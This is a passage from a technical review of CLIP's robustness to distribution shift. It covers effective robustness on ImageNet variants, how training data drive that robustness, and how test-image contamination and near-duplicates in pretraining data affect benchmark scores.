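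A model can also move above the line by becoming less accurate. If the ResNet-101 answered at random half of the time, its accuracy would fall to about 38% on ImageNet and 32% on ImageNet-V2. The line predicts about 26% on ImageNet-V2 for a model with that ImageNet accuracy, so it would have an effective robustness of 6 points, slightly more than CLIP's. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift that a modification causes, which is −32 points in this example. This problem does not affect CLIP's result, because CLIP matches the ResNet-101 on ImageNet.

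High effective robustness doesn't guarantee high accuracy. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found that supervised models were more accurate than CLIP models on most ImageNet variants, but not on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. Training on ImageNet's classes probably helped the supervised models.

Before CLIP, researchers had found almost no way to raise effective robustness on newly collected photographs. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 designed to be robust. Resistance to artificial corruptions such as blur and noise correlated with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 at only 0.24. Training on much more data sometimes helped, with notable gains of 1.1 to 2.1 points among the more accurate models, but one network trained on 300 million images showed no gain.

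CLIP's robustness advantage shrinks when researchers fit it to ImageNet. The linear probe that gained 9.2 points on ImageNet improved accuracy on only one of the five variants, ImageNet-V2. On the other four it did worse than zero-shot CLIP, by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on the sketches, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on the artworks in ImageNet-R. A probe trained on 16 images per class matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was still less robust.

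### Images chosen because one network failed

The 74-point gap on ImageNet-A is the largest in the comparison and the hardest to interpret. Two models could each classify 76% of a pool of photographs correctly, yet score very differently on a test set containing only the photographs that the first model gets wrong. The first would score 0%, while the second would still score 76% if its errors were unrelated to the first's.

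The ResNet-101 is closely related to the ResNet-50 used to filter the images, so it probably shares many of its errors. CLIP was trained differently and may share fewer. But difficult photographs tend to be difficult for both models, so the filtering probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though we can't tell from the scores how much it explains.

Taori and colleagues found another sign of the filtering. Networks less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each additional point on ImageNet came with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Fast progress on this test set may therefore mean only that newer networks no longer make a ResNet-50's mistakes.

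CLIP's mean lead over the ResNet-101 is 41 points across all five variants. Without ImageNet-A, it is still 33 points, so CLIP's advantage does not depend on that test set.

### Training data or language

CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in the number and variety of its training images, its learning from captions, its contrastive objective and its use of prompts. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested which of these differences makes CLIP robust. Earlier experiments had ruled out the number of images alone, because training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

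"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" isolates the effect of language by training two kinds of model on the same 463,622 ImageNet training images. One is a CLIP model trained with the images' original titles, descriptions and tags, recovered from Flickr. The other is an ordinary classifier trained with class labels. On most ImageNet variants, both kinds of model had roughly the same accuracy for a given ImageNet accuracy, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder improved accuracy but not effective robustness.

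A second experiment removed most of the language from a dataset that does produce robust models. YFCC-15M contains about 15 million captioned Flickr images. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the images alone, to match altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label. The fine-tuned model came close to a CLIP model trained on all the captions.

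| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Prompts and the contrastive objective did not explain the robustness either. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as answering at random would. Networks trained on ImageNet with any of several contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes almost entirely from the choice of training images. Language helps indirectly, because captions let researchers use varied web images without labelling them by hand.

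The main weakness of these experiments is the models' low accuracy. The CLIP model trained on the recovered Flickr texts reached only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, so language might still matter for models as strong as OpenAI's. Later comparisons still support the conclusion. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found CLIP models robust after pretraining on any of six web collections, but not after pretraining on the captioned ImageNet images. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) found that changing the composition of the pretraining data can raise effective robustness.

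### Which dataset counts as the reference

If training data determine robustness, ImageNet may be an unfair reference for models trained on other data. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC-15M. They also built a YFCC test set by matching captions to ImageNet class names.

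The YFCC models looked more robust on ImageNet-V2 when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the reference was the YFCC test set. A model tends to score lower on a reference dataset unlike its training data. This lowers its predicted accuracy under shift, so its actual accuracy looks surprisingly high. The problem extends beyond image-text models. Classifiers trained on ImageNet also looked robust on variants of CIFAR-10 when CIFAR-10 was the only reference.

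Shi and colleagues replaced the line with a plane that predicts accuracy under shift from two reference scores, x and y:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

For each comparison, they fitted the plane to models trained on either dataset or a mixture of the two. The table gives the mean effective robustness, in points, of 14 CLIP models they trained on 15 million pairs from LAION's web data.

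| Test set | ImageNet as the only reference | ImageNet and LAION as references |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Average | 6.0 | 0.0 |

For stronger LAION models trained by others, the average fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers once the comparison accounts for both kinds of training data.

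The LAION models' accuracy on sketches is about what their accuracy on ImageNet and LAION images predicts. This counts against the idea that CLIP's training method makes it especially robust to unfamiliar images. It doesn't make the LAION models any worse at recognising sketches, and someone who needs to classify sketches can still prefer CLIP because it is more accurate on them.

The second reference may also remove too much. If LAION's data include drawings, accuracy on LAION images partly measures accuracy on drawings, and controlling for it hides some of the advantage that ImageNet-Sketch is meant to measure. Shi and colleagues assume that the two reference datasets are closer to each other than to the shifted ones, but they acknowledge that the usual variants may no longer be a real shift for models trained on web data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that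 retraining CLIP on different selections of images changed its effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch but barely affected it on variants made of natural photographs. Using the second reference also requires knowing what data a model was trained on, so it can't be applied to OpenAI's CLIP.

### Backgrounds that mislead CLIP

Most ImageNet variants were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, looked for weaknesses of CLIP. They collected photographs of animals from iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and ran a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. For each animal, they kept the backgrounds on which this model did best and worst, if its scores on the two differed by more than 5 points. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, has 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal.

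The CLIP model used to select the difficult backgrounds recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% on grass. Other CLIP models, including some with different designs and training data, also did worse on the difficult backgrounds, while ImageNet classifiers lost less accuracy.

The selection is open to the same objection as ImageNet-A, except that here the bias would favour ImageNet classifiers. Wang and colleagues tested this by choosing the backgrounds again with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table compares how many points of accuracy models lose from easy to difficult backgrounds under each selection.

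| Model | Training data | Backgrounds chosen with CLIP | Backgrounds chosen with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-101 encoder | OpenAI's data | 19.1 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 13.6 | 22.9 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 encoder | OpenAI's data | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |

The ImageNet classifiers lost much less than CLIP under the first selection and slightly more under the second. CounterAnimal is therefore weak evidence that CLIP depends on backgrounds more than other models do. It is better evidence that CLIP has weaknesses the older variants miss, since the CLIP models lost 16 to 21 points under both selections. Averaging over OpenAI's 80 templates reduced the selecting model's loss from 30.2 points to 23.5, so part of that loss was specific to the prompt.

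Larger CLIP models and models trained on carefully filtered data lost less accuracy, but more training data did not reliably help. Wang and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model, that training with the contrastive objective can lead the model to match a caption with the background if the two occur together often enough. In another experiment, with artificially coloured backgrounds, models fine-tuned with CLIP's objective were no more robust than models fine-tuned in the ordinary way. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding that the objective is not the source of CLIP's robustness.

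The two groups of photographs may differ in more than their backgrounds. A vulture in the sky, for example, is usually further from the camera than one in a tree. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that masking the background hardly changed the gaps of about 6 and 10 points for two strong CLIP models. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the lost accuracy to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar species. It introduces COVAR, a dataset that varies these factors systematically, and tests 18 versions of CLIP on it.

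### Pose, size and other visual factors

A simpler way to separate such factors is to label them in existing photographs. In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2023) used ImageNet-X, which records how the objects in ImageNet's validation images differ from typical examples. They compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models on ten factors. For each factor, they tested whether a model was more accurate on the affected images than expected from its overall accuracy.

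CLIP models were more robust on six factors: colour, shape, texture, unusually small objects, unusually large objects, and objects of an uncommon subtype. They were less robust when the object had an unusual pose or was only partly visible. On unusual backgrounds, they followed about the same trend as the other models.

The weakness on pose is surprising but doesn't contradict CLIP's 40-point lead on ObjectNet. ObjectNet varies rotation and viewpoint by design, but its backgrounds and the source of its photographs also differ from ImageNet's, while ImageNet-X consists of ImageNet images. CLIP's lead on ObjectNet therefore doesn't show that it handles unusual poses especially well.

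Training data also affected robustness. Models trained on LAION were more robust to unusual shapes than those trained on OpenAI's data, but less robust to unusual poses and backgrounds. Tu and colleagues also tested images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. CLIP models classified these images by shape more often than the other groups of models did, but fine-tuning on ImageNet weakened this tendency.

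Some of CLIP's weaknesses come from its use of text, which an ordinary ImageNet classifier doesn't use. *From What to How* (2025) searched CLIP models for parts that contribute more than expected to confident predictions, and found over 220 failure cases. CLIP was less affected by misleading visual associations than linear classifiers were, but it did much worse with ambiguous class names and with words inside the image.

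### Newer models and new distortions

The encoders of 2025 leave much less room for improvement on the older variants. Meta's largest Perception Encoder scores 92.6% on ImageNet-A and 88.2% on ObjectNet's shared classes, compared with 85.4% on ImageNet. But it scores 80.2% on ImageNet-V2, a drop of 5.2 points from ImageNet, which is not much smaller than CLIP's 6.1-point drop in 2021.

High scores on older tests with degraded images are also hard to interpret. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, bad weather and compression errors to ImageNet's images, but such defects are common on the web, so web-trained models have probably been trained on them. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six distortions that are unlikely to appear in web training data. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. The dataset applies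 each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs, sorted into 16 broad classes such as "dog", "boat" and "chair".

Li and colleagues gave three kinds of evidence that LAION-C's distortions are new. They easily found web images resembling those in ImageNet-C. LAION-C was also further from LAION's images than ImageNet-C was, at about 70 compared with 40 on a standard measure of the distance between sets of image features. Finally, models did worse on LAION-C, but this is weak evidence of novelty because a distortion may destroy the information needed to recognise the object.

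To check that the information survives, they fine-tuned a large CLIP-based model on distorted training images.

| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |

The same model scored 99.8% on the undistorted images. Before fine-tuning, its scores were far above the 6% expected from guessing, so it could handle distortions that it had probably never seen. LAION-C is also useful for comparing models because their scores on it vary widely. Across nine models pretrained on LAION's data, the standard deviation was about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other common robustness sets.

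Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people on distorted images, which the people saw for 2.5 seconds each. The best models did far better than the best person on images distorted with stickers, geometric shapes or a checkerboard. People and models did about equally well on the other three distortions, though people beat every model when the vertical lines were at their strongest. A few years earlier, people had done far better than models on distorted images. This is some of the better evidence that recent models can cope with unfamiliar images, not just with more kinds of familiar ones.

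The main comparison gives only indirect evidence about zero-shot image-text models, because its web-trained models had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet. The models also made different mistakes from people, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models used cues such as background pixels. The dataset was difficult for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answer in words, but both date from 2024 and their successors may do better.

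## Test images that appear in the training data

A panel can only measure generalisation if its test images are new to the model. Most test images come from the web, as does the pretraining data of image-text models, so the same picture can end up in both. Developers can delete copies of test images before training, or train on everything and measure afterwards how much the copies raised the scores.

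Deleting copies before training gives a cleaner test, but only for datasets that the developers already plan to use. If someone adds a dataset later, they have to search the pretraining data again and perhaps retrain the model. Radford and colleagues therefore chose to measure the effect afterwards. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) had tried both methods on classifiers pretrained on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of about 300 million images. Fewer than 50,000 of these images matched a test image, and neither removing them before training nor removing their counterparts from the test sets changed the results much.

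### How the CLIP team looked for copies

A copy of a test image on the web is often cropped, resized or compressed, so comparing files is not enough to find it. Radford and colleagues first compared images by CLIP's own image vectors, which led to both false matches and missed copies. Pictures of different footballs, or of different flowers of one species, had almost identical vectors. Two versions of the same picture of fur or stripes could get a low similarity if different software had resized them.

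They then trained a separate network to detect copies. The software altered about 30 million images by cropping, rotation, compression and changes of colour, and the network learned to match each altered image to its original. For each test dataset, the team followed four steps:

1. Run the detector and inspect the closest matches by eye to choose a similarity threshold.
2. Put the test images above the threshold into a set called Overlap and the others into a set called Clean. The complete test set is called All.
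3. Measure zero-shot accuracy on each set. The difference All − Clean is the estimated inflation of the score.
4. Test whether accuracy on Overlap is higher than luck would explain if the true accuracy were the same as on Clean.

With many datasets, a few will pass such a test by luck, so Radford and colleagues also applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each one.

"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" found no overlap between CLIP's pretraining data and the test images in 9 of 35 datasets. Most of the nine are synthetic or specialised, such as MNIST and CLEVR, and two contain images newer than the pretraining data. Across all 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2% and the mean 3.2%. The estimated effect on accuracy exceeded 0.1 percentage points on only seven datasets, and only two of these effects were significant after correction for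 multiple comparisons. The largest estimated gain was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, a dataset of 500 bird species, where 12.1% of the images overlapped. Country211 had the largest overlap, 21.5%, but an estimated gain of only 0.2 points. Its photographs come from a public Flickr collection that also supplied part of CLIP's pretraining data.

### Why a small overlap has a small effect

Let f be the share of test images in Overlap. Accuracy on the whole test set is the weighted average of the accuracies on its two parts:

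All = f × Overlap + (1 − f) × Clean

Subtracting Clean from both sides gives

All − Clean = f × (Overlap − Clean)

On Birdsnap, CLIP was therefore about 5 points more accurate on the copied images (Overlap) than on the rest (Clean), from 0.6/0.121, but the copies make up only about an eighth of the test set. On Country211, the difference is 0.2/0.215, or about 0.9 points. The Birdsnap figure is imprecise. If the analysis used the 2,149 test images that Radford and colleagues list for their linear probes, Overlap contains about 260 images, and accuracy on so few has a standard error of up to 3 points.

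Overlap can inflate the score by at most the share f, which would happen if the model got every overlapping image right only because it had seen a copy in training. The limit is 2.2 points for a dataset with the median overlap of 2.2%, and 3.2 points for the average score over all 35 datasets, which have a mean overlap of 3.2%. The actual effect is probably far smaller, since CLIP would have classified many of the copied images correctly anyway. But many published differences between models are smaller than 3.2 points, so the limit alone isn't enough to settle a close comparison between models with different pretraining data.

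In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) searched LAION-400M for ImageNet's validation images, then tested an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION data.

| Match in LAION-400M | Share of test images | Accuracy on these images | Accuracy on the rest | Effect on the total, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.5% | 60.2% | 54.2% | 0.03 |
| Near-identical | 4.6% | 67.7% | 53.5% | 0.64 |

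A 14-point difference on the near-identical images raises the overall score by only 0.6 points.

### Missed copies and unequal images

The limit holds only if the detector finds every copy. Radford and colleagues could not check how many copies it missed among 400 million images. If it found only half the copies, the true overlap and the limit would both be twice as large. The missed copies would also remain in Clean, where they could raise accuracy and hide part of the effect.

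Duplicate detection can miss many altered copies of an image. In a test with copies that were cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise changed, the looser of the two thresholds used by Ramos and colleagues caught only 16%. They chose strict thresholds to avoid false alarms, so their overlap rates are probably too low.

All − Clean can mislead even when the detector works perfectly, because the overlapping images may be harder or easier than the clean ones. Suppose CLIP scores 70% on Clean and would score 60% on the overlapping images if it had not trained on them. If training on the copies raises the 60% to 70%, All − Clean is zero, even though the copies added ten points on those images. The true inflation is still no larger than f.

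Radford and colleagues found that the Overlap and Clean sets were not always comparable. On Kinetics-700, many of the images flagged as copies were black video frames between scenes, and accuracy on Overlap was about 20 points lower than on Clean. On CIFAR-100, whose images are tiny, many matches were similar pictures of birds or planes rather than copies. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) calls the CLIP analysis "not rigorous" because it assumes that the overlapping images resemble the rest of the test set.

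Unequal difficulty may also explain part of the 14-point difference in the table. Ramos and colleagues attribute the difference to memorisation, but if that were the whole explanation, exact copies should help at least as much as near-copies, and on ImageNet they helped less. Images with close matches on the web may be typical, easy pictures of their class. The detector relied on CLIP's image vectors, which Radford and colleagues had found to confuse similar objects with copies. Ramos and colleagues compared the matched images with a random sample of the same size, which does not control for difficulty. Testing the same images on a model trained without LAION would control for it. On a retrieval task, however, exact copies helped by about 10 points and near-copies by about 2, so memorisation may still play a part.

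### Copies with and without their labels

Ramos and colleagues use the term "full leakage" for a test image that appears in the training data with its correct label, such as a photograph of an indigo bunting captioned "indigo bunting". The model then trains on the same match it will be tested on. They use "image-only leakage" for a test image whose training caption doesn't give the label. If the bunting's caption is "Saturday morning", the model learns little that would help it name the species.

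Radford and colleagues read the captions of the copied photographs and found that they often did not mention the location, which may explain the small effect on Country211. The larger effect on Birdsnap would make sense if captions name a bird's species more often than a photograph's country, but Radford and colleagues did not report how often captions name the species.

A copy in the training data can even lower a score if its label differs from the test image's. ImageNet's own training and validation sets share some images, and Ramos and colleagues tested the effect on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Of 789 validation images with an identical copy in the training set, 778 had a different label there. The network classified only 29% of these correctly, compared with 81% of the images without an identical copy. It classified all 11 images with matching labels correctly. The network had apparently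 learned the copies' training labels, which counted as errors on the validation set.

*Captured by Captions* (2025) found that CLIP models memorise images more strongly when the images are unusual or their captions are wrong or imprecise. The images a model memorises best are therefore not always those whose captions would help it on a test.

At the other extreme, training data can contain test images along with their exact answers. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) examined datasets for training and testing software that grades image captions. One training set contained 68.4% of the samples in another dataset's test set. The average human ratings were identical for 96.7% of the duplicated image-caption pairs, so a grader trained on the first set has already been trained on most of the second set's answers.

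### Removing near-copies from DataComp

Gadre and colleagues chose to remove copies of test images before training. They compared about 16.8 billion downloaded images with the test images, using a network that had won a copy-detection competition, and removed the roughly 3% it flagged. One search could cover every contestant in DataComp's main track because the 38 tasks were known in advance and these contestants all select data from the same pool.

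On the competition's data, the detector found 80% of all copies, and 90% of the matches above its threshold were real copies. CLIP's image vectors found only 2% of all copies when their threshold was set so that 90% of matches were real.

The 3% probably overstates the number of real copies. It amounts to almost 500 million web images, but the test sets contain only about 700,000, so the detector flagged hundreds of web images per test image on average. Some pictures do circulate widely, but when copies are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false matches than real ones. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) used the same detector and threshold on other datasets, and manual inspection of the 1,195 candidate pairs confirmed only 15 copied test images.

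False alarms do little harm when developers delete images before training, since DataComp still had more images than it needed. They are a bigger problem when researchers measure the effect of duplicates after training, because they add images the model has never seen to Overlap and make duplicates look less helpful than they are.

### Audits of newer training data

Several audits from 2025 and 2026 found few copies:

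- *Bee* (2025), which introduces open training data for models that answer in words, found 29 overlapping samples among 66,682 test items.
- The 15 copies in *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* came from 25,417 test images. Removing them changed the average retrieval scores of three models by at most 0.02 points.
- *MMATR-X* (2026), on satellite and radar images, found 160 copies in one test set and none in most others. Removing them lowered the score by 0.1 points. The copies came from an older dataset whose training and test sets already shared images.

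*Bee* and *MMATR-X* compared short codes computed from the images, a method that can miss heavily altered copies. All three papers audited their own data, so their authors had an incentive to find little overlap.

A large overlap can still occur when two datasets draw on the same source. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), which introduces a Vietnamese image-text model, compared its training images with a separate captioning dataset and found near-copies of 401 of the 558 test images (71.9%). With an overlap this large, the limit on inflation is too high to rule out a large effect on the score. The developers removed the near-copies from the test set, which left 157 images.

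Medical images are especially hard to audit because chest X-rays of two different patients can look almost the same. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) compared test images with 1.85 million medical images and notes that its detector flags images of different patients taken from the same view as readily as true copies. Someone therefore has to inspect the matches before counting them as contamination.

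### New photographs of the same birds

Testing a model on images made after its pretraining data were collected requires no detector. A photograph taken in 2023 can't be in the data of a model released in 2021. *Comparative Study of CLIP’s Zero-Shot Accuracy on CUB Dataset*, a 2024 post on a George Washington University research blog, used this approach on CUB, a 2011 dataset of 200 bird species. The researchers had built two new versions, CUB-2019 and CUB-2023, with photographs from the nature website iNaturalist.

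| Model | CUB | CUB-2019 | CUB-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 51.9% | 41.5% | 40.9% |
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION-400M | 56.4% | 45.1% | 44.1% |

Both models lose 10 to 12 points on the new photographs, as expected if they had memorised the old ones. GWU's *Locating Images* tested this explanation by searching for copies of CUB's 11,788 images among the LAION-400M pictures whose captions name one of the species. It found 166 possible matches with a strict threshold and 1,234 with a loose one, but some were clearly different photographs.

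The limit from the CLIP analysis applies here too. Even if all 1,234 pairs were real copies of different test images, the overlap would be 10.5%, so copying could add at most 10.5 points, which is less than OpenCLIP's drops of 11.3 and 12.3 points. With the strict threshold, the limit is 1.4 points. The search missed dead links and captions without a species name, but copies without the species name would probably help less. Copying is therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop.

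GWU's *Understanding Dataset Bias in CLIP* found a more ordinary reason for the drop, which is that the new photographs are harder to classify. In CUB, most photographs of species such as the indigo bunting and purple finch show males, which are easier to identify. The new sets have more females and young birds, along with unusual angles, poor light and distracting backgrounds. The post does not conclude that CLIP trained too much on CUB. The drop is also similar to the 11 to 14 points that older classifiers lost on Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet images.

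A better test would match the old and new photographs for sex, age and viewpoint before comparing accuracy. It would also need fresh photographs for each generation of models, because images from 2023 may well be in the pretraining data of a model released in 2026.

### Models whose training data are secret

Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading models, so some researchers try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular image. A simple method measures the similarity the model assigns to an image and its caption, which should be higher if the model has trained on the pair. Earlier papers reported almost perfect results for CLIP models.

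Gomez (2026), in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, argues that most of this success came from a flaw in the experiments. The training pairs typically came from one dataset and the new pairs from another, so a method could succeed by telling the datasets apart. *FiMMIA* (2025) found the same flaw in most of the benchmarks for such methods that it examined.

Gomez trained CLIP models on data from DataComp's pool and held back other pairs from the same pool. With 4 million training pairs, the similarity method ranked a training pair above a new one 94% of the time. With 400 million, it did so 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A simplified mathematical model of the training predicts this decline. The average difference in similarity between training pairs and new pairs satisfies

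difference ≤ constant × T/N

where N is the number of training pairs and T the number of passes over them. With the same number of passes, a hundred times more data lowers this limit by a factor of a hundred.

This makes copies hard to detect in large models, but it also suggests that a typical copied image barely raises a score. Zero-shot classification depends on the similarity between images and text, and training on a pair increases the similarity of its image and caption only slightly. However, this result is an average over ordinary pairs, so it may not hold for a well-known test image that appears many times on the web.

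Models that answer in words allow other checks, but methods borrowed from language models can fail. One such method hides part of a test question and asks the model to fill it in, assuming that only a model that has memorised the question will succeed. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024) points out that the image often contains the missing words, so a model can read them there.

In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) change the image so that a different answer becomes correct. For example, they replace the number on a speed-limit sign and leave the rest of the scene much the same. A model that has memorised the old answer tends to get the new question wrong. To test the method, they trained two open models on the questions and answers of the MMStar benchmark.

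| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 37.8% | 69.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, after three passes over the test | 50.7% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 62.0% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2-VL, after three passes over the test | 99.0% | 56.0% |

The altered questions were easier, and the original models did better on them, but the contaminated models did worse. The method also detected contamination in models that had trained on the test data only once. Several earlier methods missed some of the contaminated models.

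Park and colleagues' method may still miss milder contamination. It flags a model that does worse on the altered questions, but the original LLaVA-1.5 did 31.5 points better on them. If memorisation had raised its score on the unaltered questions by ten points and left its score on the altered ones unchanged, it would still have passed. They also added the test questions in a final round of training, because repeating the pretraining would have cost too much. A test image that appeared once among billions of others would probably leave a much fainter trace.

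## Similar images and familiar concepts in the training data

Training data may still contain hundreds of images similar to a test image after every copy of it has been deleted, so the test may not show how well a model handles unfamiliar images. Several research groups have therefore retrained CLIP without these similar images or counted how often the tested concepts occur in its training data.

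### Removing the closest images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured how close each test image was to LAION-400M. They used the cosine similarity of CLIP's image vectors. These vectors are poor at finding exact copies, but here the team wanted to find images with similar content and style. The closeness of a test image t to a training set D is its similarity to the nearest image in D:

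s(t, D) = max over x in D of cos(t, x)

CLIP was more accurate on test images that were more similar to images in its training data. On ImageNet-Sketch, a model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified 35% of the sketches that had no close neighbour in the training data and 69% of those that had a duplicate there. As with exact copies, images with close neighbours may be easier to classify, so this correlation does not show that the neighbours caused the higher accuracy.

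Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted images from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without its internal duplicates, and trained CLIP again on the rest. Deleting the images most similar to ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on the sketches much more than deleting the same number at random. In several cases, deleting the images nearest a test set raised accuracy on handwritten digits and house numbers, which suggests that these images are not simply the best ones in LAION. They seem to be useful mainly for tests that resemble ImageNet.

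These first experiments removed 50 to 150 million images, far more than the close relatives of the test set. For a more precise test, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used ImageNet's training set as a yardstick. Each test sketch has a nearest neighbour there too, usually a less similar one. They call the full set of these nearest-neighbour similarities the similarity gap. To equalise it, they added ImageNet's training images to LAION-200M and then deleted every LAION image x for which

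cos(t, x) > s(t, ImageNet)

for any test image t. After that, the enlarged training set was no closer to any test sketch than ImageNet was. They repeated the procedure for other test sets.

| Training data | Images deleted | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | none | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without close neighbours of ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
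| Without close neighbours of ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Without close neighbours of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Deleting the close neighbours of ImageNet-Sketch from the training data lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches by 5.4 points. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP, would score about 14% on the sketches, according to the line used to calculate effective robustness. CLIP therefore led such a model by about 36 points before the deletion and 31 after. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close neighbours explain only a small part of CLIP's performance, and that the scale and diversity of its data help it learn features that generalise better.

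The procedure equalised the distance to the nearest training image but not the number of images almost as near. The pruned LAION data still had 8.9 million images with at least 90% of the permitted similarity to a test sketch, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also pointed out that deleting dog sketches similar to a test sketch of a dog left sketches of other things, such as cats or chairs, in the data. They left open whether CLIP could recognise a sketch of a dog by combining what it had learned from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs.

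### Training without drawings

In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, largely the same team removed a whole style of image. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural (photographs and realistic renderings), renditions (such as sketches and paintings) or ambiguous. They then trained classifiers on most of these labels and set them to accept an image only when the classification was very likely to be correct. The classifiers selected 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from LAION-200M. They also found about 11 million renditions in the data that remained after the 2023 deletions for all six test sets.

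The team then trained CLIP on several datasets of 57 million images each. They tested the models on the usual test sets after removing images of the wrong style.

| Training data | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

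The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random sample. It was slightly more accurate on natural images, so it had not become worse in general. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, which suggests that adding photographs does not solve the problem.

The two sets of measurements are compatible, although the paper says this "directly challenges" the 2023 study. CLIP can recognise a sketch without very similar images in its training data, but it does much worse when that data contains no drawings. The 31-point lead that remained in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that CLIP can handle a style missing from its training data. Some ability transfers, since 17.8% is far above guessing on tests with hundreds of classes.

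### Combining a familiar class with a familiar style

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, studied the question about cats and dogs. They trained small CLIP models on captioned photographs and added images from DomainNet, which depicts the same classes in clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches. All the models learned from photographs of the tested classes. The table gives their accuracy on sketches of those classes.

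| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| The four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The four other styles and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| The four other styles and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| All five styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Adding other styles raised accuracy on sketches by more than 10 points even when the training data contained no sketches. Surprisingly, adding sketches of other DomainNet classes did not help. Kempf and colleagues suspected that because the models saw sketches of only some classes, they learned to assign every sketch to one of those classes. Those classes were among the possible answers in the test, so this would cause errors. Adding sketches of classes that were not possible answers raised accuracy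 to 36.9%.

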